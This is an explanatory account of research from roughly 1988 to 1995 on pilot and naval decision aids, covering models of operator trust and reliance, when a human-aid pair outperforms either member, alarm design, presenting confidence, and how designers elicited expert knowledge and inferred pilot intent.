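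### Riley's equations

Riley put nearly every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. *Accuracy* is the share of decisions that are right. *Self-confidence*, the counterpart of trust, is the pilot's estimate of the chance that their own next decision will be right. *Compliance* is Riley's name for reliance, expressed as a probability.

Trust changes at this rate:

rate of change = (machine accuracy − trust) ÷ (20 × clip) × (1 − duration)

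Trust rises towards the aid's real accuracy if the aid is better than the pilot thinks, and falls if it is worse. "Clip" is a switch in DYNAMO, the simulation language Riley used. Here it equals 1.7 when the aid's accuracy is at least as high as the pilot's trust, and 0.3 when it is lower. The printed equation runs "20" and "clip" together after a division sign, so clip could be read as a multiplier or a divisor. Riley wanted trust to fall faster than it rises, which fits only the divisor, since a multiplier would make trust rise almost six times faster than it fell. With clip as a divisor, rising trust closes one thirty-fourth of the gap in each unit of time, and falling trust closes one sixth. Ignoring a built-in delay, trust takes about 24 units to climb halfway to the aid's true accuracy but only about 4 to drop halfway. "Duration" grows with experience and makes trust harder to shift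 in either direction.

These choices came from a review of the psychology of trust and probability. People tend to form strong opinions from a few early cases and then resist changing them. Riley noted that no one had yet tested the idea that trust is easier to destroy than to rebuild.

The next equation turns trust into reliance:

compliance = √((1 − self-confidence) × trust)

A pilot who is certain of being right never hands anything over, however good the aid is, and neither does a pilot who has no trust in it. Between those extremes, self-doubt and trust both raise compliance. The last equation gives the result for the pair:

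system accuracy = operator accuracy + compliance × (machine accuracy − operator accuracy)

If a pilot is right 70% of the time and knows it, but has a trust of only 0.5 in an aid that is right 90% of the time, compliance is √(0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.39. System accuracy is then 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2, or about 0.78. The pair is more accurate than the pilot alone but well below the aid alone.

Workload affects compliance by changing the pilot's self-confidence. If a busy spell cuts this pilot's self-confidence from 0.7 to 0.3, compliance rises to 0.59 even though trust hasn't changed. Riley thought this could explain how an aid recovers after a failure, because a pilot too busy to do without it will use it again and may see it perform well.

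Risk was harder to model because the studies Riley reviewed did not settle whether danger makes people rely on a machine more or less. The model therefore let risk act through self-confidence as well. In 1988, Robert Taylor had collected ratings of tactical decisions in two-seat Tornados. He and two colleagues later wrote in the Defence Research Agency volume that risky decisions required a lot of trust in the other crew member, but that people gave little trust when a decision needed much judgement and left much doubt. The gap between the trust required and the trust given would therefore be largest for decisions that were both risky and doubtful.

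Riley called some of the constants arbitrary and said that nobody had yet tested the model on people working with machines. A more basic limit is that the pair can never be more accurate than its better member, because compliance lies between 0 and 1 and system accuracy therefore lies between the pilot's and the aid's. Even if the pilot in the example knows both accuracies exactly, and so trusts the aid at 0.9, compliance rises only to 0.52 and the pair is right 80% of the time, ten points below the aid. The model may be a fair description of how people behave, but it gives no reason to pair the two except that the pilot insists on being involved.

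### When a pair can beat its better member

The limit comes from using a single compliance figure for every decision, whether the aid is right or wrong. Suppose instead that half the contacts come when the radar is clear and half when an enemy is jamming it. The aid labels 95% of contacts correctly when the radar is clear and 65% under jamming, or 80% overall. The pilot labels 75% correctly in both conditions. A pilot who follows the aid when the radar is clear and ignores it under jamming will be right 85% of the time, better than either alone.

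But the pilot has to recognise the jamming. If the pilot identifies the condition correctly in a fraction *q* of cases, the pair is right in 70 + 15*q* per cent of them, so it does better than the aid alone only if *q* is more than two-thirds. If the pilot guesses the condition by tossing a coin, the pair is right in 77.5 per cent of cases, which is the average of the two members' scores and the same situation that Riley described.

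The pilot also has to do well on the contacts that the aid often gets wrong. If the pilot still averages 75%, but scores 85% with a clear radar and 65% under jamming, then pilot and aid do worse on the same contacts. Switching between them gains nothing, and the pair can do no better than the 80% that the aid would manage alone.

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989) had worked through similar cases but included the time it takes to consider advice, which Riley left out. In its opening example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user 60%. The user accepts half the aid's recommendations without being able to tell good ones from bad. After rejecting a recommendation, the user has less time to solve the problem and gets only 40% right. Together they are right 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 55%, of the time. The user would do better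 working without the aid (60%), and better still always following its advice (70%).

They then gave the user some discrimination:

| How the user treats the advice | Aid alone | User alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts half of it, good or bad | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Accepts 70% of good advice and 30% of bad | 70% | 60% | 66% |
| Accepts 90% of good advice and 10% of bad | 55% | 60% | 68% |
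| Predicts own success correctly 70% of the time, and asks the aid only when expecting to fail | 70% | 60% | 74% |

With moderate discrimination, the pair does better than the user alone but not better than the aid alone. In the third case, the aid is worse than the user but still adds eight points. In the last case, the user needs only a fair idea of his or her own limits, with no insight into the aid, and saves time by deciding whether to consult it before starting on the problem. If the two made their errors independently, at least one of them would have the right answer 88% of the time, so even this user falls well short of the best result the pair could achieve.

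The same paper understates the effect of shared errors. Lehner and colleagues supposed that the aid gets right every problem that the user would get right, and found that the pair in the second row would then score 67%. They compared this with 68%, misquoting their own 66%, and called the effect small but negative. The comparison was also uneven, because the new calculation left out the time penalty. If the user keeps the full 60% after rejecting advice in both versions, the pair scores 74% with independent errors and 67% with shared ones, a loss of seven points, which is not small. With errors shared to that extent, even perfect discrimination could not lift the pair above 70%, because the user is never right when the aid is wrong.

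Lehner and colleagues concluded that designing aids to imitate human experts might be a mistake. This raises doubts about the electronic crewmember, whose rules came mainly from interviews with aircrew. The researchers suggested that designers explain to users how an aid works, have the aid flag cases where data are missing or where small changes would alter its advice, and teach users about their own overconfidence. An earlier study by Lehner and a colleague had found that even a basic understanding of an expert system greatly improved people's results with it.

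### Operators and alarms

Engineers had faced the same problem with alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed flight decks, automated factories and power-plant control rooms, where a person acts as an "alerted monitor", watching a process with help from an automated monitor. They used *signal detection theory*, which separates two things that a simple score mixes up. Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell a real event from background noise. The response criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before reporting one. Lowering an alarm's criterion catches more real events but also causes more false alarms, while its sensitivity stays the same.

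Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 contacts are real threats. An alarm that catches 9 of them and also sounds for 5% of the harmless contacts will go off about 59 times, and about 50 of those alarms will be false. With a stricter criterion, it might catch 7 threats and sound for 1% of the harmless contacts, going off about 17 times in all. The first alarm misses fewer threats, but its operator finds nothing wrong about five times out of six and may stop looking. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a later paper on such warnings, reports that Sorkin and Woods showed that a person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. A designer who tunes the alarm to perform best on its own can therefore make the operator and alarm perform worse together.

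*The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* reports an experiment in which people and an automatic alarm looked for abnormal states while the people also did a tracking task. The person and the alarm worked from the same, partly separate, or entirely separate information. Here too, the more their information overlapped, the lower their combined sensitivity. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks.

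### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

It might seem that stated confidence would solve all this. If pilot and aid each know how sure they are, and their confidence is calibrated, the pair could follow whichever is surer. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this can fail badly. An invented set of 100 contacts shows how:

- For 40 of them, pilot and aid are both 80% sure that the contact is hostile. All 40 are hostile.
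- For another 40, both are 60% sure that it is friendly. Half are friendly.
- For the last 20, one member is 80% sure that the contact is hostile and the other 60% sure that it is friendly. Each takes the hostile view in 10 of these cases. All 20 are friendly.

Both members are perfectly calibrated. Each says "hostile" 50 times with 80% confidence and is right 40 times, and says "friendly" 50 times with 60% confidence and is right 30 times, so each is right 70% of the time overall. But the more confident member is wrong whenever the two disagree, so a pair that follows that member is right only 60% of the time. A pair that had kept a record of past disagreements would follow the less confident member and be right 80% of the time.

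The theorem covers every fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. Unless the rule effectively always follows the same member, it does worse than the less accurate member in some situations. The exception is when a member is completely certain, because a calibrated "100%" is never wrong. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one member could make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. To do more than that safely, the pair needs either independent errors, which nobody can guarantee between a person and a machine, or data on how the two perform together.

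This limits the usefulness of a label such as "70% sure", which the British Aerospace test pilots had asked for. Even if the label is calibrated, the pilot cannot tell from it how often the aid is right when it shows that figure *and the pilot disagrees*, which is when the pilot has a decision to make.

### Showing the pilot a probability

A separate question was whether pilots could use such a number. The 1987 paper on workload and situation awareness had described two ways for an electronic crewmember to handle doubtful data. The crewmember could attach probabilities to its output for the pilot to weigh, or it could resolve the doubt itself with rules, which would save the pilot effort but hide information that might matter later.

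In work published in 1990, Stephen Selcon tested the effect of showing people the probabilities of different options. Endsley and Kiris (1993) summarise the results in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*. People decided faster and felt more confident when the probabilities were clearly different, but when the probabilities were close, people took longer than they did without them.

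The aid's probabilities helped least in ambiguous cases, where a pilot would most want help. If the aid gives one escape route 90% and two others 5% each, the choice is practically made. If it gives them 40, 35 and 25%, the pilot has little basis for choosing. Hesitating is then reasonable if the pilot can find better evidence in the extra seconds. Otherwise it wastes time, because the aid rates the top two options as nearly equal.

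Endsley and Kiris then compared ways of showing a simulated expert system's confidence, testing 45 US Air Force pilots, who averaged 2,092 flight hours, and 45 students. Each person was given one of five conditions: percentages, "high, medium or low", thermometer-like bars, ranks, or no confidence information. The test used ten still pictures of a tactical display, each with three possible actions, and six driving problems adapted from Selcon's work, in which people chose a route by time and fuel. Ten experienced fighter pilots had supplied the knowledge behind the recommendations for the aircraft task.

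People who saw the words decided in 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 for ranks, 12.9 for no confidence information, 14.0 for bars and 14.7 for percentages. Decisions were significantly faster with words than in any other condition. In the aircraft task, they were slower with percentages than with no confidence information, but this difference was not significant over both tasks combined.

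None of the formats made people choose the recommended option more often, and none made them significantly more confident. Students passed over the best option in 42% of the aircraft problems and pilots in 23%. The students knew nothing about air combat, yet they were as likely to pick a low-probability action when the display showed its probability as when it did not. Endsley and Kiris thought the students might have distrusted the system or not cared about the outcome, and suggested that designers look for a way to present advice that does not depend on probabilities.

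The experiment is better evidence about reading speed than about combat. Nobody was flying, the pictures did not move, and "best" meant what the simulated system recommended. "High" also covers a wide range. A pilot may reasonably fire on 95% and hold back on 70%, but can't make that choice if the display uses the same word for both. Still, taking in advice did require effort. Endsley and Kiris cite an earlier flight simulation in which having to ask an expert system for advice took enough effort to worsen overall performance. When the advice appeared automatically, people did better than without it.

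### What naval operators knew about their aid

In the Defence Research Agency volume, A. Simpson and George Brander reported on their study at sea of the Data Fusion Technology Demonstrator System, a working prototype aid for a warship's operations room. The system combined reports from different sensors into a single picture and proposed an identity for each contact. Simpson and Brander used questionnaires, interviews, video and software logs from trials in June 1992 and February 1993.

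After the first trial, 50% of the operators said they trusted the system, 25% did not and 25% weren't sure. After the second, 40% trusted it, 20% did not and 40% weren't sure. The share who were unsure grew even though the share who thought they knew how accurate the system was rose from 50% to 90%.

Their answers about predictability partly explain this. After the second trial, 80% were unsure whether the system was predictable, and the other 20% said it was not always predictable. Their doubt was justified because the system could reach different conclusions from the same input. The operators had learned how often it was wrong but not when. In terms of the radar example, they knew the 80% figure but could not tell the clear half from the jammed half. Simpson and Brander concluded that a trustworthy system must be competent and must let its operators predict the pattern of its errors. They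 cited an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray in which a small variable error damaged trust as much as a large constant error, which an operator can correct for.

In the second trial, the operators made 818 attempts to change the system's judgement of whether a contact was hostile and 648 to change its judgement of the contact's type. Some had information that the system lacked, such as a lookout's sighting or a voice report, and separate evidence like this makes a second opinion useful. Some objected to a particular rule, such as one that labelled contacts moving at 25 knots as aircraft instead of ships. Most could give no better reason than a gut feeling. Simpson and Brander did not report how many of the changes were correct, so the trials cannot show whether operator and system together did better than the system alone.

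Explanations were a disappointment. Ninety per cent of operators said after the second trial that they asked for them often or very often, but the logs and videos showed that they rarely did. The system expressed its doubt as "penalty points" against each possible identity, in a window that nobody opened during the recorded periods. Operators wanted something clearer, preferably a graphic. (Designers had written the explanations mainly to help developers check the software, which can't have helped.)

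About 40% of operators said they would never accept a conclusion if they disagreed with the reasoning behind it, and Simpson and Brander recommended more research on whether an aid should reason as its users do. In the same volume, C. R. Ovenden and A. F. Starr of Smiths Industries were pleased by the comment "It thinks like I do" about a prototype warning system for airliners. Lehner and colleagues would have been more wary, because an aid that thinks like the pilot is easy to trust but also likely to make the pilot's mistakes. An aid can be easy to trust without repeating those mistakes if it explains itself in familiar terms but draws on evidence that the pilot doesn't have. The test pilots interviewed by Hicks and Ross cared less about reasoning and expected trust to grow when a system repeatedly "got it more right" than they did.

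The naval study does not report the number of respondents, but its proportions, given in even quarters and tenths, suggest there were few. Crews changed between trials, training varied, and poor sensor performance affected the results. None of the factors that operators named as important was related to the trust they reported.

### Failures that people did not notice

Riley's trust equation assumes that pilots notice when an aid's performance changes. Taylor, Shadrake and Haugh tested a similar idea at the Defence Research Agency, where they studied aids that take on more work as demands rise. They wanted to see what happens to trust when such an aid stops helping at the wrong moment.

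Twelve staff members, none of them aircrew, did three tasks at once on a computer. They kept a target centred with a joystick, corrected four gauges when they drifted, and moved fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. They always controlled the target manually, but the computer could help with the gauges and the fuel or take them over. Each person worked through four five-minute scenarios in which events came faster and faster. In two of them the computer gave more help as the work increased. In the other two it began to help and warned that it was about to take over one task completely, but then handed that task back just after the busiest period started. The researchers had told the participants that the computer's judgement was imperfect and that they might have to make up for it.

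Only three of the twelve participants noticed that the computer had announced it was taking over and then had not done so. Ratings of its reliability, accuracy and dependability were slightly but not significantly higher after the cooperative scenarios, and trust hardly changed. The failures did not clearly harm performance either. The only significant difference was in the fuel levels, where the worst results came from a cooperative scenario. People seem to have managed the fuel better by hand than the computer did.

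Taylor and colleagues suggested that people could not tell extra work caused by the situation from extra work caused by the aid, because both appeared on the same screen in the same form. They just worked harder, and if they then made mistakes, they were likely to blame themselves. Performance was related to how well people felt they understood the situation, while trust was related to how reliable they thought the computer was. Trust fell as the consequences of relying on the computer looked more serious.

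The lack of a significant effect proves little, because the study had only twelve participants and put them in no real danger. The researchers also questioned the screen layout and the quality of the simulated automation. The failed takeover is more persuasive evidence, because nine participants missed it even though they had been told to watch for poor timing. A lapse that people don't notice cannot lower their trust in an aid, whatever the equation predicts. It can even raise the trust of others, because a commander who sees only the team's results may credit the aid with work that the pilot did.

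The findings are also relevant to dynamic function allocation. Taylor and colleagues endorsed William Rouse's First Law of Adaptive Aiding, under which a computer may take tasks from a person but must not give them back on its own initiative. If a system does hand tasks back, they wanted it to confirm first that the operator is willing and ready. Yadrick, Judge and Riley's modes would need that safeguard, because they step down to less automation when the aid's confidence falls.

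### "Near", "high" and fuzzy logic

The organisers of the 1994 workshop, in their statement of objectives in the Defence Research Agency volume, attributed part of the problem to the vague concepts by which crews often judge, such as high, low, near or far. They suggested that the best aids might be those that can work with inexact data, such as aids based on *fuzzy logic*.

In ordinary logic, a contact is either near or not. If the boundary is 30 miles, a contact at 29.9 miles triggers the rules for near contacts and one at 30.1 miles does not, although no pilot would treat them differently. Fuzzy logic lets a statement be true to a degree. A designer might make a contact fully near at 10 miles, not near at all at 50, and partly near in between, so one at 26 miles is near to degree 0.6. If the same contact is high to degree 0.8, a common rule gives "near and high" the smaller of the two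 values, 0.6. The aid's response can then increase gradually as the contact approaches, and the designer can write rules in words that aircrew use.

Ovenden and Starr's warning system used fuzzy reasoning to help find the original fault when a failure set off alarms in several connected systems at once. It took into account the degree to which each reading, such as fuel-pump pressure, looked abnormal. The method suited the task because pressure passes gradually from normal to low.

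A supporter of probability theory can reply that most of what a pilot needs to know is not vague. A contact at 26 miles either can or cannot hit the aircraft with a missile in the next minute. The aid should calculate the chance of that from range, speed and sensor error, without using the word "near". If the word does matter, it can be given a probability too, such as the share of pilots who would call 26 miles near. The fuzzy rule for "and", which takes the smaller of two values, also gives absurd results when applied to facts. If a contact is equally likely to be hostile or friendly, the rule makes it "hostile and friendly" to degree 0.5, when the chance of its being both is zero. A supporter of fuzzy logic can answer that the rule was never meant for facts. Something can sensibly be half near and half not near, and the 0.6 describes how well a word fits, not how likely anything is.

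Signal detection theory has trouble with borderline cases. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that it classes every state of the world as either signal or noise, and they propose a fuzzy version for analysing the performance of people and machines.

Probability has a practical advantage for a pilot deciding whether to rely on an aid, because past results can show whether the aid is right about 70% of the time when it reports "70%". They can't show whether 26 miles is "near" to degree 0.6 or 0.7. Fuzzy rules may help an aid reach its conclusion, but the confidence it reports has to be a probability if anyone is to check it.

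## What the aid has to know, 1988 to 1995

Before an aid can report how sure it is, somebody has to give it the knowledge to reach a conclusion. Ordinary expert systems, such as the programs that diagnosed blood diseases in the 1980s, needed knowledge of only one task. The doctor entered the test results, read the answer and decided what to do. The program needed no information about what the doctor was thinking or what jobs the doctor expected of it.

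An electronic crewmember also needs to know about its partner and how the work is divided. If fuel is running low on the way home, the aid has to calculate which airfields are within reach. If the pilot has already turned towards a tanker, it has to recognise this, because a warning would only be a distraction. It also has to keep track of whether it may move fuel between tanks by itself, and whether the pilot assumes it has already done so. An aid that knows only about fuel can give correct advice when the pilot has no use for it, or fail to do a job that the pilot thinks it is doing.

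### Getting knowledge out of experts

General interview questions were a poor way to learn about the task from the people who did it. J. R. Catford of GEC Avionics, who described Britain's Mission Management Aid project in the Wright Laboratory volume, reported that it was hard to get coherent and consistent views from pilots by asking open questions about future systems. The project team instead built trial displays and had aircrew choose between them. René Amalberti and Gilles Champigneux found that interviews about particular missions the pilots had flown were a good starting point.

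Past missions are less helpful when the equipment does not exist yet. Jeremy Clare and two colleagues at Cambridge Consultants had this problem with an aid for a naval helicopter, which they set in a scenario after 2000. In the Defence Research Agency volume, they pointed out that an experienced operator is not an expert on a future system. The operator has to guess how it would be used, and guesses about different parts may conflict. They therefore combined operators' knowledge of the tasks with engineers' knowledge of the new sensors and planners' knowledge of the likely missions. They also started from ready-made outlines of common types of reasoning, which helped the interviewers see what was still missing. Their outline for classifying ships was based on ruling out possible identities instead of confirming one, so that the aid would not call a contact friendly while there was still a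 small chance it was hostile.

R. D. Ellis and colleagues at the Defence Research Agency used similar outlines from a European method called KADS, which sorts knowledge into four layers:

- **Domain:** the things in the expert's world, such as ships and sensors.
- **Inference:** single steps of reasoning, for example from a radar emission to a type of ship.
- **Task:** the sequence of steps that makes up a job.
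- **Strategy:** when to switch from one job to another.

This was enough to build a first prototype of an anti-ship aid. But the group's older aid, for hunting submarines, had shown that such prototypes lack a good representation of the tactical situation. Most of the older aid's faults came from this, and the operators found it difficult or impossible to describe how they saw the situation in enough detail for a program.

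Ellis and colleagues tried to measure what the operators could not describe. During simulated sorties, they took snapshots of the display and recorded a set of measurements for each sonobuoy, a floating listening device that the crew drops into the sea, along with whether the operator had chosen to monitor it. A *repertory grid* analysis then grouped buoys with similar measurements. An expert who looked at the groups found that they matched the buoys' positions relative to one another, at the centre or the edge of the line, which nobody had seen in the numbers. Another analysis placed the buoys on a two-dimensional map according to their measurements. If monitored and ignored buoys landed in the same place, the operator had either used information that the measurements missed or made a mistake. The map could not show which, so somebody still had to judge, as with the buoy marked "Mistake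 by Operator!" on the published map.

*Case-based reasoning* avoids much of this work by storing solved problems instead of rules. R. V. Magaldi of British Airways described Caseline, a demonstration system for engineers supporting the Boeing 747-400. It held about 200 past defects and the repairs that had fixed them. An engineer entered a fault message, a system number or a description in words, and the software retrieved the closest matches. If the old repair failed, the engineer could modify it and store the successful version as a new case.

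Magaldi liked the method partly because it took little of the experts' time and partly because maintenance engineers already ask themselves whether they have seen a problem before. But Magaldi gave no figures for how often Caseline found the right repair. An engineer on the ground could also check its suggestion against the maintenance manual, which remained the final authority, whereas a pilot under attack can't make such a check. The closest past engagement may also differ from the present one in a crucial detail, such as a new type of missile.

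The French Copilote Electronique team concluded that interviews and questionnaires could provide an initial design but not knowledge reliable enough for a pilot's aid. They also wanted to test and correct the knowledge in a simulator.

### Deriving a plan from a model of the aircraft

Keith Levi and colleagues at Honeywell tried to have a computer write the tactical plans. Their example in the Wright Laboratory volume was a manoeuvre against a missile site with a Doppler radar, which picks out an aircraft by how fast it is approaching or receding. An aircraft that circles the site at a constant distance neither approaches nor recedes, so the radar may lose it. To fly the circle, the pilot has to keep the site at about a right angle to the aircraft's nose.

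The tactics planner in the Pilot's Associate stored almost none of this reasoning. It had a rule for selecting the manoeuvre when a site was tracking the aircraft, and another for suggesting a new heading if the aircraft strayed too far from the right angle. Leaving out the reasons made the planner fast but the rules hard to write. Different engineers wrote the same plan differently, and so did the same engineer on different days.

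Levi and colleagues separated the reasons from the fast rules. They wrote simple general rules about how aircraft and radars behave, then used *explanation-based learning* to turn them into plans:

1. A pilot flies the manoeuvre once in a simulator, and the radar switches from tracking the aircraft to searching for it.
2. The program uses the general rules to construct an explanation of how the pilot's actions produced that result.
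3. It removes the intermediate steps and replaces the details of that flight with variables. The result is a general rule that an aircraft is safe from a tracking site if the site lies within 7.5 degrees of a right angle to its nose.
4. It sorts the conditions largely by whether the pilot can easily control them. The pilot can't control whether the radar is tracking, so that becomes a condition for selecting the plan. The pilot can control the heading, so that becomes advice to give while the plan is running.

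One flight is enough because the general rules explain why the manoeuvre worked. A purely statistical method would need many flights to separate the effect of the heading from everything else the pilot happened to do. But any mistake in the general rules gets into every plan derived from them. If the rules ignore a second missile site, the program will produce a plausible explanation for a manoeuvre that turns the aircraft towards it.

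The method also exposed an error in a plan that an engineer had written by hand. The engineer had left out TRACK-ID, a parameter the pilot's display system uses to identify the site the manoeuvre is meant to defeat, and the omission had caused a serious simulator bug that went undetected for a long time. The program's version of the same plan included the parameter. A person writing the plan can take the site for granted, but the program's explanation concerned a particular site throughout, so the site's identity stayed in the rule.

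In 1990 the group had not finished automating the last translation into the planner's format, and Levi and colleagues admitted that its claim that a small set of general rules could generate many plans was a conjecture. Four years later, Christopher Miller and Victor Riley reported in the Defence Research Agency volume that the completed system had cut the time to develop a new plan from about a week to about an hour. The system also listed the information a pilot would need while carrying out each plan. Raters judged these lists as accurate as engineers' lists, and more complete and consistent. This is good evidence that the method worked on the problem they chose, which was mainly defeating missile sites. It doesn't show that the method would save work for a whole air war, because someone would still have to write the general rules for it, and Miller and Riley acknowledged that this was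 hard work too.

### How expert and novice pilots differ

Amalberti and Champigneux described four years of field studies of French pilots on fast, low-level reconnaissance missions. The pilots spent 50 to 65 minutes preparing and 45 to 60 minutes flying. By take-off they had already solved many of the problems they might meet, in ways that suited their own abilities.

Experts could find their way by small landmarks, which gave them more routes to choose from. Novices looked for large landmarks and so flew further overall. Between the front line and the target, however, novices planned fewer turning points and more direct legs, because they were less able to judge the terrain. Two pilots given the same orders could therefore produce very different but acceptable plans. An aid that tried to improve a novice's plan by substituting the shortest route might produce one that the novice could not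 fly.

In the air, controlling the aircraft always came first. Pilots thought ahead about navigation and tactics only when the flight was stable and they had quickly checked that things were as they expected. They made these checks at the end of each series of short-term actions, every 20 to 30 seconds. In one check, the pilot compared the engine temperature in degrees Celsius with the speed in knots, because the two numbers matched in steady low-level flight. No physical law makes them match, and the pilots knew that the trick worked only in those conditions. An engineer would probably not think to put it in a rule base. A designer who replaced the temperature gauge with a light that came on only when the engine was too hot would unknowingly remove the check.

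None of the pilots flew the plan exactly, and the less experienced ones departed from it more. Novices feared taking off late, so they planned a detour near the start that would let them make up lost time with a short cut. Near the target, the guidance led them onto a direct heading. It showed the target's location accurately but did not account for how easily a novice would abandon the plan.

Amalberti and Champigneux concluded that the less experienced the pilot, the more closely the aid's reasoning should resemble the pilot's own. They wanted the aid to adjust its solutions to the pilot's expertise and the state of the flight, but not to copy pilots, since computers are better at some things. They reported patterns without saying how many pilots showed them, so the study is more useful for design ideas than for measuring how much experience matters.

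George Brander came to a similar question by considering the warship's Principal Warfare Officer, whom he compared to a copilot. He used the psychologist Gary Klein's model of *recognition-primed decisions*, which describes how experts decide under time pressure. An expert recognises the situation as a familiar type, thinks of a suitable response and imagines carrying it out. If the response would work, the expert goes ahead. If not, the expert adapts it, and looks for another only if it can't be made to work. Novices are more inclined to compare options and look for evidence to confirm their early ideas.

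If Klein is right, a ranked list of options suits how novices decide better than how experts decide. An expert might get more from an aid that pointed out a flaw in the response they already had in mind. Brander thought that warfare officers behaved much as Klein's model describes, but nobody had tested this.

Recognition also has a limit, which Brander thought an aid could help with. Officers practise a set response to a missile and another to a torpedo, but the two may need the same people and equipment at the same time. Anecdotal evidence suggested that officers would then respond only to the torpedo, because a hole below the waterline is worse than a hole in the deck. The Admiralty Research Establishment had ordered a demonstration system that would combine the two responses into a single list of actions. Brander worried that officers would have no basis for accepting a combination they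 did not recognise, especially as it would rest on calculations they did not have time to do themselves.

### Knowing who does what

John Zenyuh and colleagues at Search Technology, a company that had worked on the Pilot's Associate, noticed that experienced crews in two-seat combat aircraft might speak to each other only once every 10 to 15 seconds. Each evidently had a good idea of what the other would do without being asked. The team considered giving the aid psychological models of the pilot's intentions, workload and attention, but in its experience such models were ineffective because they depended on mental states the aid could not observe. Pilots also said they would more readily accept help based on things they could see for themselves.

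Zenyuh and colleagues therefore tried to define the aid's permissions by events. They began with principles every pilot accepted, such as never letting the system seize control, and added detail until a programmer could use them. The rule about seizing control became a permission for the aid to recover the aircraft and hold it straight and level if it was about to hit the ground and the recovery was beyond the pilot's physical and mental abilities. This version still depends on a judgement about the pilot's mind, which they were trying to avoid. Their simpler example works better. The landing gear should be down on final approach, so the aid can warn the pilot if it is up, whatever the reason.

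Pilots of a single-seat aircraft gave the aid some of this knowledge when they used the Mission Support Tool to divide the tasks before take-off. It is harder to supply when the aid works with two people. Miller and Riley, working on a helicopter aid, noted that the two crew members would trade tasks during a flight, so the aid would have to track who was doing what. It would also have to make clear whether it was passing on an order from the senior crew member or making its own suggestion.

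### Working out what the pilot intends

In the Wright Laboratory volume, Robert Yadrick, Carol Lynn Judge and Riley described intent inference as working out the pilot's most likely actions in the circumstances, and insisted that it was not mind-reading. If it worked, the aid could prepare the right display or take over the right task without discussing it with the pilot.

The French study contains an example of how hard this can be. Some pilots expected a radar to detect them and planned to accelerate past it, so they slowed down beforehand to avoid reaching the target early. Suppose a pilot will fly through 18 nautical miles of radar coverage at 540 knots instead of the planned 450, which saves 24 seconds. To offset that, the pilot can fly the preceding 30 miles at about 410 knots. Several minutes before the radar, the aid can observe only that the pilot is slowing down for no apparent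 reason.

**Rules and scripts.** A rule might be that a pilot who slows down with a healthy engine is trying to save fuel. The aid would then offer a more economical route, which the pilot does not want. A script lists the events that normally occur on a leg, in order. If the script has no slowdown at this point, the aid may treat the change as a mistake and warn that the aircraft will be late. An engineer can add a rule about accelerating past radars, but then a pilot who slows down to let a wingman catch up will trigger that rule.

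**Plan-goal graphs.** Lockheed's graph linked actions to the plans they might belong to, and plans to the goals they might serve. The aid searches upwards from the slowdown for a goal that the pilot is likely to have. This is more flexible than a script because one action can have several explanations. But if nobody has entered the plan of slowing down and then accelerating, the search will return another explanation, such as saving fuel. *Plan Recognition For Intelligent Interfaces* (1988), an abstract from Bell Labs, traces this kind of error to designers typically assuming that everybody's knowledge of plans was valid and complete, so that one library would do for all. Even a complete library can fail if the pilot's beliefs about the situation differ from the aid's data. If the aid calculates that a hill will hide the aircraft from the radar, it has no reason to expect the pilot to speed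 up. To explain the slowdown, it has to account for what the pilot believes, even when the pilot is wrong.

Yadrick and colleagues proposed a statistical model that would describe each situation by things the aircraft could measure, such as the type of threat, its distance and the defences still available. They would then use expert judgements or simulated flights to find which tactics went with which patterns. They suggested using a neural network or discriminant analysis, which finds the combination of measurements that best separates groups of cases. Nobody would have to explain the tactics in words. However, such a model predicts whatever is most common in its data. If 70 of every 100 pilots who slow down at this point are running early and 30 are preparing to accelerate, it will predict that all 100 are running early and be wrong about the 30. If a squadron then adopts the new tactic,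 the prediction will be wrong most of the time until somebody collects new data. Yadrick and colleagues called the approach promising but not yet adequately developed or tested.

An aid can also keep several explanations of a pilot's actions open. *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems* (1988), a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a prototype that used the phase of flight, the pilot's activity and radar findings to estimate the probabilities of the pilot's competing goals as the flight went on. Suppose a pilot slows down, and only one slowdown in ten comes before a dash past a radar. The pilot then prepares the chaff, which pilots do 80% of the time before a dash and 10% of the time otherwise. Of every 100 slowdowns, pilots would prepare the chaff in 8 of the 10 that come before a dash and 9 of the other 90, so the probability of a dash has risen from 10% to 8 in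 17, or 47%. The aid should not act on that yet, but it can stop offering to save fuel. In *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, Goldman, Geib and Miller later developed a more general probabilistic method for reasoning back from actions to the plans that might explain them.

Probabilities help only if the true explanation is among those the aid considers. Miller and Riley suggested relying less on identifying the exact plan. Goals come before plans and are more general, so they should be easier to follow. An aid that has recognised only that the pilot wants to reach the target on time and undetected can still keep the radar and the arrival time on the display. They also wanted the crew to be able to tell the aid their goals when the benefit justified the small extra effort, though the aid should never depend on being told.

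### Can anyone write expertise down as rules?

Some critics thought the whole effort rested on a mistake. Yadrick and colleagues cited Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who had argued in 1986 that rules and scripts are not flexible enough to represent how people think in complex situations. However many rules an engineer writes, a new circumstance may require another. The dispute is partly about whether experts have learned rules that they no longer notice following, which a patient interviewer can recover, or have learned to recognise situations directly, as in Klein's model. In the second case, the rules they give in an interview may be explanations they made up afterwards.

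Research from the period gives the critics some support. The operators studied by Ellis and colleagues could not describe how they saw the sonobuoy display. Brander observed that decisions in an operations room often just seem to happen, and that people can justify them only afterwards. The French pilots' temperature check was a rule of sorts, but it was useful only to someone who could tell when it no longer applied.

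One reply was to make only loose predictions and correct them by watching what the pilot did next. Yadrick and colleagues thought this workable but cumbersome and expensive, and as much reacting to the pilot as predicting. Researchers who use case-based reasoning accept much of the criticism and store experience instead of rules. Levi and colleagues' method is a different answer, because its general rules describe aircraft and radars rather than the expert's mind. Physics can be used to explain why a manoeuvre works even when the pilot can't.

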